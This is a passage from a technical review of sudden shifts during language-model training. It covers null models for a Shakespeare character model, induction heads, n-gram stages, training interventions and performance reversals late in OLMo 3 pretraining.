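The changes also don't all happen at the same time. They overlap, but are spread over more than a hundred steps of a 600-step run. Hong and Hong place the cusps at steps 230 to 250, but they describe step 300 as still "approaching" the transition, with the dispersion not yet flipped. Elsewhere they call step 250 the onset and step 350 the transition band. Growth in correct vocabulary speeds up from step 250 to step 400.

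### What the null model doesn't explain

The binomial calculation gives the dispersion and KL for any value of $p$, but it doesn't determine how $p$ changes during training. Hong and Hong don't plot $p$, so it could have risen steadily or jumped within twenty steps. A jump would be a sudden shift in the output, even if the Poisson statistics added no evidence for it.

The temporary reversal is harder to explain. Hong and Hong report that the dispersion of correct words returns towards 1 at the transition while KL peaks. This can't happen under the null model, because a dispersion near 1 means that $p$ is small and KL is near zero. If the dispersion had not yet flipped at step 300, then $p$ was still below 0.5, and assuming it was no higher at step 240, the null KL there would be at most 0.10 nats. A much higher peak would be good evidence that the words were not independent.

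The combination that Hong and Hong describe, a dispersion close to the Poisson value with a large KL divergence from Poisson, would not necessarily be evidence of a phase transition, because repetitive text can also produce it. Suppose half of a text repeats a three-word cycle with one correct word, and the other half repeats a three-word cycle with two. Half the windows then have 7 correct words and half have 14. The dispersion is 1.17, close to the Poisson value, but the KL divergence is 1.98 nats because the histogram has only two bars.

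The reversal may also have been small, since the reported dispersion is near 1 both before and during the transition. At about five or six characters per word, including the space, 30,000 characters make roughly 250 windows. Near $D=1$, the standard error is about $\sqrt{2/250} \approx 0.09$ for one seed and 0.04 for the average of five. If the counts fall into ten categories, the KL estimate has an upward bias of around 0.02 nats, which is several times the true value at $p=0.1$ but too small to produce a large peak.

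The null model also doesn't account for the peak in distinct incorrect words. Hong and Hong take this peak to mean that the transformer makes more errors around step 250 than before. But they counted distinct incorrect words rather than total errors, and that count can grow while the error rate falls. Suppose the transformer generates 6,000 words, and the share of words that are correct and the share of errors that are new both equal $p$, which rises from 0 to 1. The number of distinct errors is then $6{,}000\,p(1-p)$, which peaks at 1,500 when $p = 0.5$. This example produces a peak without any barrier, though it can't explain a sharp peak.

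Evidence from a similar model suggests fast learning without an obvious jump. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025), in *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, trained character models on ten million words and tested whether they gave a real word a higher probability than a similar made-up one. Accuracy on common words rose quickly, along curves they describe as power laws, and their 3.73-million-parameter model ended at 98.9%. But they had only nineteen checkpoints, so a cusp lasting twenty steps could easily have fallen between two of them.

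### The decoding setting

Hong and Hong describe their decoding as "temperature T=1.0, greedy top-1 unless otherwise noted". These are two different procedures, because temperature has no effect on greedy decoding.

The difference matters a great deal for a text of 30,000 characters. The model sees at most the last 128 characters, so a greedy text repeats forever once the same 128 characters recur. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) finds that coherent text occupies only a narrow range of temperatures between repetition and incoherence. If a greedy text settled into alternating correct and incorrect words, every window would have 10 or 11 correct words, giving a dispersion of 0.02 and a KL of 1.42 nats, instead of the 0.5 and 0.10 expected from independent words. A small change in the weights could then switch the text to another loop and move every curve at once.

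The paper contains hints of both procedures. Repeated fragments such as "th, th, th" suggest greedy decoding, while a surge of different incorrect words is more likely with sampling. Loops would have to change at nearly the same step in all five seeds to produce a sharp cusp in the average, so they are less likely to be the whole explanation.

Hong and Hong acknowledge that other decoding methods might move the apparent transition, though they expect it to remain. They also note that they tested one architecture on one dataset, that their marking may misclassify rare but valid words, and that they have not connected the output statistics to changes inside the network. They leave tests on other model sizes to future work.

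### Runs that would settle it

The model is small enough to retrain cheaply, and the first two checks need only the text that Hong and Hong have already generated.

1. Plot $p$ for each seed, together with the sum of the two dispersion values. If $p$ rises smoothly and the sum stays near 1, the flip needs no further explanation.
2. Shuffle the words within each generated text and recalculate everything. Shuffling keeps $p$, word lengths and vocabulary the same but destroys the order of the words. A cusp in dispersion or KL that survives shuffling comes from the share of correct words, and one that disappears comes from their arrangement.
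3. Retrain with a checkpoint every five steps from step 200 to step 400. Generate several texts from each, some greedily and some at temperature 1, and keep the two sets apart.
4. Repeat the word counts using only longer words. *Learning from Context* (2026) measures the share of generated words of at least five or six letters that appear in a dictionary built from separate test text. Random letters rarely pass that test.
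5. At every checkpoint, track the log-odds of real words against matched non-words, using the pairs from Bunzeck and Zarrieß's kind of test but without reducing them to right or wrong. A jump in these log-odds would be much harder to attribute to the marking of words.
6. Calculate the exact next-character divergence between neighbouring checkpoints on held-out text. Tiny Shakespeare's usual validation set has 111,540 characters, so each checkpoint needs only about 7 million probabilities. A peak at steps 230 to 250 would show a change in the output distribution without any generated text, word list or Poisson fit.
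7. Change the learning rate and the batch size in separate runs, and see whether the cusp stays at the same step, at the same number of characters or at the same loss.

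## Linking a shift to what the model has learned

Those runs could show that Hong and Hong's model changed abruptly, but not what it learned at that moment. Researchers have made more progress on that question with larger language models. They compare the outputs with very simple models of language, examine the network's components at the same checkpoints and, in the most convincing studies, change the training to see whether the shift still happens.

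### From uniform guesses to the use of context

The best-explained shift so far occurs near step 256, when Pythia models trained from different seeds start to diverge. Fehlauer and colleagues divide training into four phases. The models' output is nearly uniform until about step 16, then reflects word frequencies until step 256. From then until about step 2,000, the models use context in ways that differ by seed, and afterward they slowly reconverge. The smallest models hardly reconverge, and finish about as far apart as they began.

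Evidence other than timing also supports these phases. If the models ignore context in the first two phases, the seeds should disagree by about the same amount on every prompt, and the amount should vary widely between prompts once the models start to use context. Fehlauer and colleagues found this pattern across their 4,662 tokens. After step 256, the seeds also diverged more on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on words such as "the" and "of", and more on rare tokens than on common ones. On rare tokens, the finished models were further apart than the untrained ones. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the learning-rate warm-up, which covers most of the first three phases, may distort the results.

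It may seem odd that runs can grow apart while all of them improve. Suppose the text continues a certain prompt with "stove", and two runs divide their probability among "stove", "table" and "floor":

| Stage | Run 1 | Run 2 | Loss of each run | KL between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies only | 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Early use of context | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
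| Later | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The loss depends only on the probability of "stove", so the two runs can improve equally while they make opposite mistakes. As they get better, they can differ less, because the total variation between two runs can't exceed the sum of their total variations from the text. In the second row each run is 0.7 from the text, so the sum is 1.4, which sets no limit because total variation can't exceed 1 anyway. In the third row each is 0.2 away, so the runs can be at most 0.4 apart. The smallest Pythia models may finish training too far from the text for this limit to keep them close to each other.

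### Longer and longer word patterns

The model learns many different things in the third phase. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) divides this phase using n-gram models, which predict each word from the $n-1$ words before it by counting how often such sequences occur in a body of text. The unigram model is the case $n=1$, and a bigram model ($n=2$) uses one preceding word.

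One study examined 1,418 checkpoints, including Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. For about 78,000 words in ordinary sentences, it compared the log-probability from each checkpoint with the log-probabilities from n-gram models built on the same training text. The correlation peaked first with the unigram model, then with the bigram model, and so on up to $n=5$. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, especially in large models.

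They then predicted each checkpoint's log-probabilities from three quantities: a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. At the peak of the unigram stage, these explained 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The share then fell, but from then on it stayed at or above half, even in the largest models. So at the turn in the seed divergence, simple counting can account for nearly all of what the models predict.

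The same order appeared in 12 models that Michaelov and colleagues trained with two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, which don't use a transformer's attention heads. The formation of attention heads therefore can't explain the n-gram stages in those models.

The order of the peaks doesn't show that any stage began suddenly. A model that steadily learned to use more context would also match the bigram model best before it matched the trigram model best.

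Two findings about seeds appear to conflict, but the difference in measures probably explains most of this. In the models that Michaelov and colleagues trained, log-probabilities from different seeds, and even different designs, had a correlation of at least 0.93 at every checkpoint from step 80 on. Yet Fehlauer and colleagues saw Pythia seeds move sharply apart after step 256. A correlation across words is high as long as both models rate the same words as likely or unlikely, even if their distributions differ. Fehlauer and colleagues give the example of two unigram models that differ only in temperature, whose log-probabilities would be almost perfectly correlated.

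### Do the early changes happen at the same time?

Researchers often connect these early shifts with induction heads, which continue repeated patterns by copying earlier tokens. This copying takes two attention heads in different layers. A head in an earlier layer stores, at each position, which token came just before. The induction head attends to positions where the stored token matches the current one, and raises the probability of the tokens at those positions. In the sequence A B C A, it attends to B, because the stored token there is A, and raises the probability that B comes next. Neither head can copy anything alone, which may partly explain why copying appears so quickly.

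To detect induction heads, researchers feed the network a random sequence of tokens twice. They measure how much of a head's attention goes from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, dated the transition to the first checkpoint at which this score passes a threshold. Aoyama and colleagues dated it to the first bend in the score. Fehlauer and colleagues used a measure of output instead: how much better the model predicts a text's 500th token when it sees the preceding 400 tokens rather than just 50.

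For Pythia, the dates are as follows:

| Change | Source | Models | Training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds are closest together, then start to diverge | Fehlauer and colleagues | 14 to 410 million parameters | About 256 |
| Most deep-layer states move into the region typical of trained models | Song and colleagues | 1.4 billion | Between 256 and 512 |
| Induction heads start to form | Aoyama and colleagues | Formula for all sizes | About 390 |
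| The attention score passes a threshold | Aoyama and Wilcox | 70 to 410 million | Between 512 and 1,000 |
| Longer context starts to help much more, and seeds start to reconverge | Fehlauer and colleagues | 14 to 410 million | About 2,000 |

The first three rows could describe one event, but their agreement isn't very surprising because Pythia has only eight checkpoints from step 16 to step 2,000. If two unrelated changes each fell on one of the eight at random, they would land on the same checkpoint or on neighbouring ones about a third of the time.

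Induction heads appear in three of the rows, explicitly or through their effects, and the dates differ by a factor of five. These dates could mark stages of a single process, in which the heads begin to form, strengthen and finally have a clear effect on the output. But such a wide range makes it easy to match induction heads to different shifts. Fehlauer and colleagues noticed that the seeds begin to reconverge when longer context starts to help, and suggest that induction heads may stabilise training. Using the date of 390, one could equally suggest that induction heads make the seeds diverge.

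A better test is to change the training recipe and check whether the two events move together. A language model's probabilities predict how long people take to read each word, and these predictions improve early in training and then often get worse. Aoyama and Wilcox tested whether the predictions peak when specialised attention heads form. They trained small GPT-2 models with various batch sizes, which made the heads form at different points in training. On three of four sets of reading data, the predictions were best at about the time the heads formed, even though that time varied between models by a factor of about a thousand.

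The n-gram stages and induction heads don't seem to move together in this way. Michaelov and colleagues found that models trained on OpenWebText, a web corpus, generally entered the n-gram stages in fewer steps than Pythia, though each step covered only a quarter as much text. With batches of that size, induction heads would start to form at about step 780 by Aoyama and colleagues' formula, twice as late as in Pythia. If both results are right, the n-gram stages began earlier than in Pythia and induction heads later, so they are unlikely to be the same event. However, step 780 is predicted, not measured, and the two training recipes differ in more than batch size.

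### Finding breakthroughs under a smooth loss

In all these studies, the researchers chose in advance what to look for, such as copying or word frequency. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method that searches for shifts without a list of skills. It splits each change in the loss by example and by direction in weight space.

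A direction is a particular combination of changes to the weights. Any training step is a sum of movements along many directions, and each movement may help with some examples and harm others. The method has four steps:

1. At regular points in training, find the directions in which the loss curves most strongly, and add them to a list. Each new direction must be perpendicular to those already on it.
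2. For every example and every direction on the list, calculate how much of the change in loss came from movement along that direction.
3. Add up these contributions over training. The result is a separate loss curve for each pair of example and direction.
4. For each direction, group the examples whose curves have similar shapes, and look for what the examples in a group have in common.

For example $x$ and direction $b$, the contribution in step 2 is

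$$\Delta L_b(x) \approx (b\cdot\nabla L(x))\,(b\cdot\Delta\theta) + \tfrac12\,\lambda_b(x)\,(b\cdot\Delta\theta)^2$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights, $\nabla L(x)$ is the slope of the example's loss and $\lambda_b(x)$ is its curvature along $b$. Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate this curvature from the curvature for the whole dataset. If the weights move by 0.2 along a direction where the slope is −3, and by 0.1 along another where it is +4, the contributions are −0.6 and +0.4, leaving out curvature. The example's loss then falls by only 0.2, even though the movement along the first direction lowered it by 0.6.

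Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a network with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped output digits by their ordinary loss curves, the groups reflected the digit's position (hundreds, tens and so on) but not whether the sum required carrying a 1. At most 51% of the digits in any group involved a carry. With POLCA, 97% of the digits in one group did. This was the best of many groups, since each direction produces its own set, but a group from one of the first two directions reached 90%.

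They then applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter model they had trained on English Wikipedia. Some groups had a clear grammatical theme, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along one direction, the loss curves for two kinds of noun phrase mirrored each other, so a movement that helped with one kind harmed the other. One group contained phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital", and the other contained similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list.

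In the arithmetic task, 36% of the POLCA groups had what Kangaslahti and colleagues call a hidden breakthrough, after the average loss had levelled off. None of the groups based on ordinary loss did. This is weaker evidence of suddenness than it sounds, because their test finds the point where each curve bends most and checks whether that point comes late, on average, in the group. Even a curve that bends only slightly has such a point. The plotted curves are stronger evidence, because several do change quickly.

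The hidden breakthroughs are also not sudden shifts in the output distribution. For the groups that Kangaslahti and colleagues plot, the ordinary loss stays fairly smooth while the loss along one direction drops, so the probability of the right token doesn't jump, unlike in the toy model with a thousand prompts. POLCA is more useful for suggesting what the network was learning during a shift already found in the outputs. It needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and Kangaslahti and colleagues tested it only on small models.

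### Changing the training to test a cause

A change inside a network that coincides with a shift in its output may be the cause, a side effect or a separate result of the same training. One way to find out is to disable a component in a saved checkpoint. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses this approach on a task where models at one stage do worse than chance because they favour a name repeated in the prompt over the correct one. The researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average to find the head whose replacement most weakened the finished model's preference for the correct name. They then traced that head back through earlier checkpoints. The heads that suppress the repeated name develop later than the tendency to copy it.

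Such an experiment shows whether a trained network relies on a component, but the network might have learned the task without it. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* compares the problem to the human tailbone. A structure can be useless and still be so entangled with its surroundings that removing it does damage. To find out whether a component matters for learning, researchers have to intervene during training.

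The 2023 study did this with BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. Between steps 20,000 and 30,000, BERT's loss dropped steeply. Some attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, and soon afterwards the model got much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The researchers retrained it with an extra term in the loss:

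$$L = L_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} a_{ij}$$

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically related words, and $a_{ij}$ is the strongest attention between the two. A positive $\lambda$ penalises this attention and a negative one rewards it. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, were:

| Training | Loss | Accuracy on grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalty throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
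| Reward throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalty for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

With the penalty in place throughout, neither the attention pattern nor the later jump in grammar appeared. This is much stronger evidence of a link than the order of events alone. The researchers' conclusion that the attention pattern is necessary for complex grammar goes a little too far, because the penalised model still scored well above the 50% expected from guessing. The penalty may also have harmed the model in other ways, since grammatically related words are often close together and a model needs to attend to nearby words for many reasons. Stronger grammatical attention also didn't mean better grammar, either when training rewarded it or across ordinary runs with different seeds.

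Aoyama and Wilcox later used the same kind of penalty on two-layer GPT-2 models, which predict the next token as current language models do. Penalising grammatical attention lowered grammar scores again. In separate runs, penalising the attention pattern of induction heads nearly eliminated that pattern and made the models worse at using context.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran the closest recent equivalent at a larger scale in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, changing which tokens the model learns from and leaving its attention alone. They trained models with a billion parameters on Pythia's recipe for 19,900 steps. Whenever a pair of neighbouring tokens had already occurred in the same text, they left the second token of the repeated pair out of the loss. Copying could have predicted that token, so leaving it out meant that the loss did not reward learning to copy. This removed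 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

At step 5,000, an ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence correctly 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the altered model. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, scored 93.5%, so the altered model's low score came from which tokens it ignored, not how many. The ordinary model also suddenly improved at predicting tokens late in a text relative to early ones. The altered model showed no such jump, and neither did the ordinary model when Şahin and colleagues measured only tokens that it couldn't have copied. The sudden shift in the loss therefore comes mostly from the model learning to copy.

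Many researchers had taken this shift as the moment when models start to learn from examples in the prompt more generally. Şahin and colleagues tested that with 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying. In one task, the model should answer "Cairo" when given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". The altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. When the examples never contained the right answer, the altered model scored higher, 22.1% against 15.1%, and both models acquired the ability at about the same time.

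The broader ability evidently doesn't need the sudden shift, but it may still need some copying. The altered model still had some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, and by the end it could continue about a third of the random sequences. Scores were near 20%, so the result may not hold in more capable models. The main results come from one seed per condition, though a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

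Fehlauer and colleagues' measure of context use is similar to the one that Şahin and colleagues found to reflect copying, so the rise near step 2,000 in the last row of the timing table probably shows that copying had become effective. If copying makes the seeds reconverge, seeds trained without credit for copying should stay further apart.

An intervention is even more convincing if it can move a shift in both directions. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) took a language model with 3 million parameters and estimated how each part of the network would respond if the training data contained slightly more of a given token in a given context. If $\chi$ is the table of these responses and $dh$ is a small change to the data, the network's structure changes by $d\mu = \chi\,dh$. They inverted this equation to find the smallest change in the data that would produce a chosen change in the network.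 Giving extra weight to the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit made the circuit form earlier, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it.

Aoyama and colleagues also varied how repetitive the training text was. More repetition made the attention score for induction heads rise more steeply and end higher, but had no significant effect on when the rise began. That depended mainly on how much text the model processed at each step. So one factor can cause a shift while another determines its timing, and searching the batches just before the shift may reveal neither.

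### What a physicist would require

Even a shift with a known cause may not be a phase transition in the physical sense. A physicist would first look for an order parameter. For Pythia 1.4B, Song and colleagues propose the fraction of deep-layer states in the region typical of trained models. But this fraction was also high at step 0, before the model had learned anything.

They therefore add a second quantity, which measures how much each layer continues the previous layer's movement. It averages about 0.29 in untrained networks and about zero in trained ones. In Pythia it drops between steps 256 and 512, the same interval in which the fraction jumps. Averaging the two phases' values, weighted by the fraction of states in each, reproduces the drop. That fits the idea that two phases coexist, but it also means that the drop and the jump are hardly independent evidence.

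Song and colleagues use the training step as the system's temperature, which raises a more basic difficulty. A physicist can hold water at 99 °C until it settles and then measure it, but a network at step 400 hasn't settled and will change if training continues. The training step is closer to time than to temperature, and a system can change quickly over time without a phase transition.

Properties of the training data are a better analogue of temperature, because researchers can fix them for a whole run. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text with different amounts of repetition. They varied how often a token recurs in a text, $P_A$, and how often it is then followed by the same token as before, $P_B$. Induction heads formed when roughly

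$$P_B > 0.156 \times P_A^{-0.378}$$

If tokens recur at 10% of positions, for example, the boundary is at $P_B \approx 0.37$. The change across it is gradual. According to their fitted curve, $P_B$ has to roughly double for the attention score to go from 12% to 88% of its full range, which looks like a crossover, at least in a two-layer model.

The next step would be to measure whether this width shrinks in larger models, as it should in a true transition. For changes during training, the evidence is thin. Song and colleagues followed the training of one model size. They expect the band where their two phases overlap to narrow in deeper networks, but this is a prediction. Fehlauer and colleagues compared five sizes and found turns at similar steps, but with checkpoints that double in step number, they couldn't have seen whether the turn was narrower in the larger models. Aoyama and colleagues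 did find that induction heads form more steeply in models that read longer texts. They attribute this to the extra repetition in longer texts, and extra repetition had the same effect when they kept the length fixed. (Longer outputs can also sharpen a shift without any change in the network's size.)

Some transitions also show hysteresis, meaning that the state depends on the direction of approach. Pure water can stay liquid well below 0 °C, but ice doesn't stay solid above it. Researchers can't run training backwards, but they can change a setting and later restore it. In the BERT study, they came close to this by penalizing grammatical attention and removing the penalty at various steps. The attention pattern appeared as usual or even sooner after a brief penalty, but after a long one the sudden rise in grammatical attention never came, even though the model was now training on the ordinary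 loss. The models turned out worst when the researchers removed the penalty near step 6,000, while another abrupt change was under way.

This is clear evidence that the model's training history matters, but a proper test for hysteresis would raise and lower the penalty slowly, let the model settle at each level, and check whether the pattern disappears at one level and returns at another. If the model recovered after much longer training, it would only have been slow to adjust, which is not hysteresis.

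The most demanding criterion is critical scaling, which applies to continuous transitions. Near the critical point, the order parameter $m$ for systems of different sizes $N$ should follow a single curve after rescaling:

$$m(c, N) = N^{-a}\, g\big((c-c_0)\,N^{b}\big)$$

Here $c$ is the control parameter, $c_0$ is its critical value, and $a$ and $b$ are the same for every size. Many curves look similar when two exponents can be adjusted freely, so the test needs several sizes and many closely spaced measurements near $c_0$. Pythia's public checkpoints are too sparse for this between steps 256 and 2,000. Repeating the 160-million-parameter run, which has a checkpoint every 50 steps, at four or five other sizes with the same data and learning rate would show whether an early shift gets narrower as models grow.

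## Judging shifts that reverse late in pretraining

Most of the early shifts in Pythia last, but the dip in OLMo 3's arithmetic, which came after more than 2 trillion tokens, was gone by the next checkpoint. Wen and colleagues found many such reversals in OLMo 3 and Apertus. They call these reversals mode-hopping because they think the models switch back and forth between two ways of answering. The reversals look real, but the evidence for two separate modes is weaker.

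### Prompts with a tempting wrong answer

In most of the tests, a shallow pattern points to one answer and the task itself points to another:

| Test | Tempting answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sums, after examples whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on | The next number in the sequence | The actual result |
| Questions, after examples that all have the same answer | The same answer again | The actual answer |
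| Film reviews, after examples with "positive" and "negative" swapped | The usual label | The swapped label |
| Surprising facts and common misconceptions | What sounds true | What is true |
| Trick puzzles, such as the price of a bat and a ball | The intuitive answer | The calculated answer |
| Questions about an unnamed person, after about 90 to 100 facts about them | None defined | Further facts about that person |

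In the arithmetic test, the prompt contains 32 examples with the answers 1 to 32, followed by a problem such as 68 − 62. Continuing the sequence would give 33, but the right answer is 6. Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answers, so badly formatted text couldn't count as a mistake.

Between 2.17 and 2.21 trillion tokens, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model's accuracy on 494 sums fell from 81% to 0% and back. At the middle checkpoint, it gave the next number in the sequence a higher probability than the right answer on essentially all the sums. A loss of skill at arithmetic can't fully explain this, because a model choosing between the two answers at random would be right half the time.

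The questions about an unnamed person also produced large swings. One prompt gave 90 facts about Hitler, such as the name of his dog, each harmless on its own. From 2 trillion tokens on, the model named him about 90% of the time. On questions that required a further step, such as the name of his doctor, its accuracy swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. The test has only five questions per person, so a change on one question can move accuracy by up to 20 points, even with 200 sampled answers per question.

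### Ordinary fluctuation in test scores

If all test scores fluctuated this much, the reversals would need no special explanation. Wen and colleagues therefore ran ten ordinary tests on the same models and found stable scores. The comparison is close for the film reviews and similar datasets, where they report accuracy of 80% to 100% throughout training with the labels the right way round. For the sums, the closest comparison would be the same 32 examples in shuffled order, which would keep the arithmetic and remove the sequence.

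A stable average can hide a lot of change in individual answers, because answers that become right partly offset answers that become wrong. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. Many individual answers kept switching between right and wrong well beyond early training, and larger models were no steadier. But the largest model's average score on multiple-choice questions had a standard deviation of only 2.9 points over the last fifth of its checkpoints.

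Changes in the answers to the 494 sums don't cancel out. If each answer independently had an 81% chance of being right, the score would have a standard deviation of 1.8 points and would never get near zero. But every prompt contains a sequence that the model can wrongly continue instead of giving the sum, so a single change in how strongly the model continues sequences can affect all the answers at once.

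Shifts can also reverse on an ordinary benchmark. Ettinger and colleagues dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from their OLMo 3 tests because models usually oscillated between predicting the more common answer and the less common one.

A damaged checkpoint is an unlikely explanation for the dip, since it would probably have lowered the ordinary scores too.

### How far the log-odds moved

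Wen and colleagues also checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the reversals. Instead of accuracy, they plotted the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, and the swings remained. This is useful, because a flip caused by a tiny change in probability would barely show on such a plot. But the difference is still a poor measure of how suddenly the model changed. If the two probabilities add up to 1 and $z$ is the log-odds of the right answer,

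$$P(\text{right}) - P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{e^z-1}{e^z+1} = \tanh\frac{z}{2}$$

This curve is S-shaped, like the curve for probability. When $z$ falls from 2 to −2, the difference falls from 0.76 to −0.76, and outside that range it changes much less.

The appendices plot accuracy against computation instead of the number of tokens, but they don't plot log-odds. For a single model, computation is proportional to the number of tokens, so changing the axis can't make a swing more or less sharp.

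The published accuracies allow a rough estimate. Suppose the log-odds of the 494 sums follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. For 81% of them to be positive, the mean must be $0.88s$. For all of them to be negative, it must be about $-3s$. The average log-odds therefore moved by about $3.9s$ between the two checkpoints, and then moved back. How large a change that is depends on how much the sums differ from one another:

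| Spread between sums, $s$ | Mean log-odds at 81% | Mean log-odds at 0% | Change in the odds | Average difference in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 2.6-fold | 0.11 to −0.35 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −3.0 | 48-fold | 0.35 to −0.86 |
| 2 | 1.8 | −6.0 | 2,300-fold | 0.50 to −0.97 |

If the sums are very similar, as they might be after the same 32 examples, a modest change in the odds is enough to reverse nearly every answer, but if they vary widely, the model must have changed a great deal to do so. The last column shows that probability plots can help rule out the first case but are much less useful for distinguishing the second from the third.

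The null model that moves each logit steadily from one checkpoint to a later one is unsuitable here, because the scores at 2.17 and 2.21 trillion tokens are almost the same and a steady path between them would probably produce no dip. A fairer null model would let the log-odds fluctuate at random around a value near zero, which would give high scores at some checkpoints and scores near zero at others, without separate modes.

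If the model switches between two modes, its average log-odds should cluster around two values, with few checkpoints in between. OLMo 3 has hundreds of public checkpoints, so a histogram of their average log-odds could show whether there are two clusters or one.

### One more training step and five merged checkpoints

Networks often train at learning rates so high that the weights bounce from one side of a valley in the loss to the other. If this bouncing caused the reversals, one more training step should often change the answers. Wen and colleagues loaded a checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 with its saved optimiser state and trained it for one step on randomly chosen documents. The probabilities hardly changed, even though they tried several batch sizes and learning rates up to 0.01, about 17 times the peak rate in the original run.

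That is good evidence against bouncing from step to step, but it doesn't rule out slower wandering. Ettinger and colleagues used batches of about 8 million tokens for this model, so the 20 billion tokens between checkpoints take about 2,400 steps. If each step changed the log-odds by 0.001, the total change by the next checkpoint would be 2.4 if every step went in the same direction, but typically about 0.05 if the directions were random. The one-step test doesn't show which of these is closer to the truth.

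A longer test would restart training from 2.17 trillion tokens several times, each time with different documents, and save a checkpoint every hundred steps. The learning rate at that point was still about 73% of its peak. Repeating the test at a much lower rate would show whether the swings get smaller.

Wen and colleagues also merged five consecutive checkpoints by averaging their weights. This reduced the swings on the tests with number and letter sequences but didn't remove them. Nishida and colleagues explain that merging should help because, when checkpoints are close together, the merged model's score is approximately the average of the checkpoints' scores. In their experiments, merging 2 to 20 checkpoints made ordinary scores steadier, and larger groups worked better.

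But merging can't repair a deep dip. Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer to a question are 1, 1, −6, 1 and 1 at five consecutive checkpoints, and that they change linearly with the weights. The merged model has log-odds of −0.4, so it gets the question wrong. Every merge of five consecutive checkpoints that includes the bad one also gets it wrong, so one wrong answer becomes five in a row.

Random fluctuations would also remain after merging. Averaging five independent values reduces their standard deviation by a factor of only 2.2, which isn't enough to prevent reversals when the average log-odds are close to zero. The swings that remained after merging are therefore expected under either explanation.

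### Competition for capacity

Wen and colleagues suggest that the cause is limited capacity. In their account, the parts of the network that solve a task properly must compete with simpler ones that formed early in training, and the text in each stretch of training may determine which prevail. In the abstract of a May 2026 version, they wrote that the data "decides which circuits win", but in the September abstract they write only that it may do so.

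The difference between the two model sizes fits this account. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 stayed near 0% accuracy throughout training on a letter-counting test in which all the examples had the same answer. The larger model answered such questions correctly more often, but could suddenly fail. But larger models are better at most things, so almost any explanation would predict this difference.

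In a more direct experiment, Wen and colleagues changed the training text. They took a checkpoint from the middle of the larger model's run and continued training it on three selections of the original data. One was random. They chose the other two based on how the score on the sums had changed in the original run, with one intended to favour the sequence and the other the right answer. The score kept swinging with the random selection but settled in the intended direction with each of the other two.

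This shows that training text can control the behaviour, at least from one starting checkpoint and on the same test that guided the selection. It is weaker evidence about capacity, because text that rewards continuing sequences would probably push any model towards continuing them, regardless of its spare capacity.

The developers had shuffled the text, so it is also puzzling that ordinary stretches of the run would differ enough to matter. By Ettinger and colleagues' figures, 20 billion tokens contain more than 10 million documents. If one document in a thousand taught the relevant behaviour, each stretch would have over 10,000 such documents, and chance would change that number by only about 1%. If only one in a million did, the number would vary by about 30%. The explanation therefore seems to require either very rare texts or a strong effect from the most recent few hundred steps. In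 the second case, the dip at 2.19 trillion tokens may have been very short.

Wen and colleagues say that all their checkpoints come from training on randomly shuffled data, which rules out changes in the data mixture. That is true of the main stage of OLMo 3, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues changed the mixture several times while training Apertus and also doubled the batch size. They did keep the learning rate constant from the end of warm-up until 13.5 trillion tokens, so changes in the rate can't explain reversals between those points. Apertus has just over 40 public checkpoints across 15 trillion tokens, so neighbouring checkpoints are several hundred billion tokens apart on average. A reversal between two of them is therefore much weaker evidence of suddenness than one in OLMo 3.

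### Different tests reverse at different times

Scores on different tests mostly don't rise and fall together, as they should if the whole model switched modes. On the tests with swapped labels, the correlation across checkpoints between scores on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, was only 0.43. The correlation between sentiment tests and topic tests was below 0.1. Correlations were higher in larger models, but still usually low.

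Correlations between a dataset and paraphrased versions of it were strong, however. This is some of the best evidence that the reversals are real, because measurement noise wouldn't repeat on reworded questions. Each checkpoint evidently responds in its own stable way to a particular kind of prompt. The word "mode" is misleading if it suggests a state of the whole model.

The low correlations may be partly due to scoring the tests by accuracy. When the model is far from switching its answers on a test, its accuracy stays near 0% or 100% even if the log-odds rise and fall with those of another test. Correlating the log-odds instead would avoid this problem and might reveal more shared movement.

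### Why the average output barely moves

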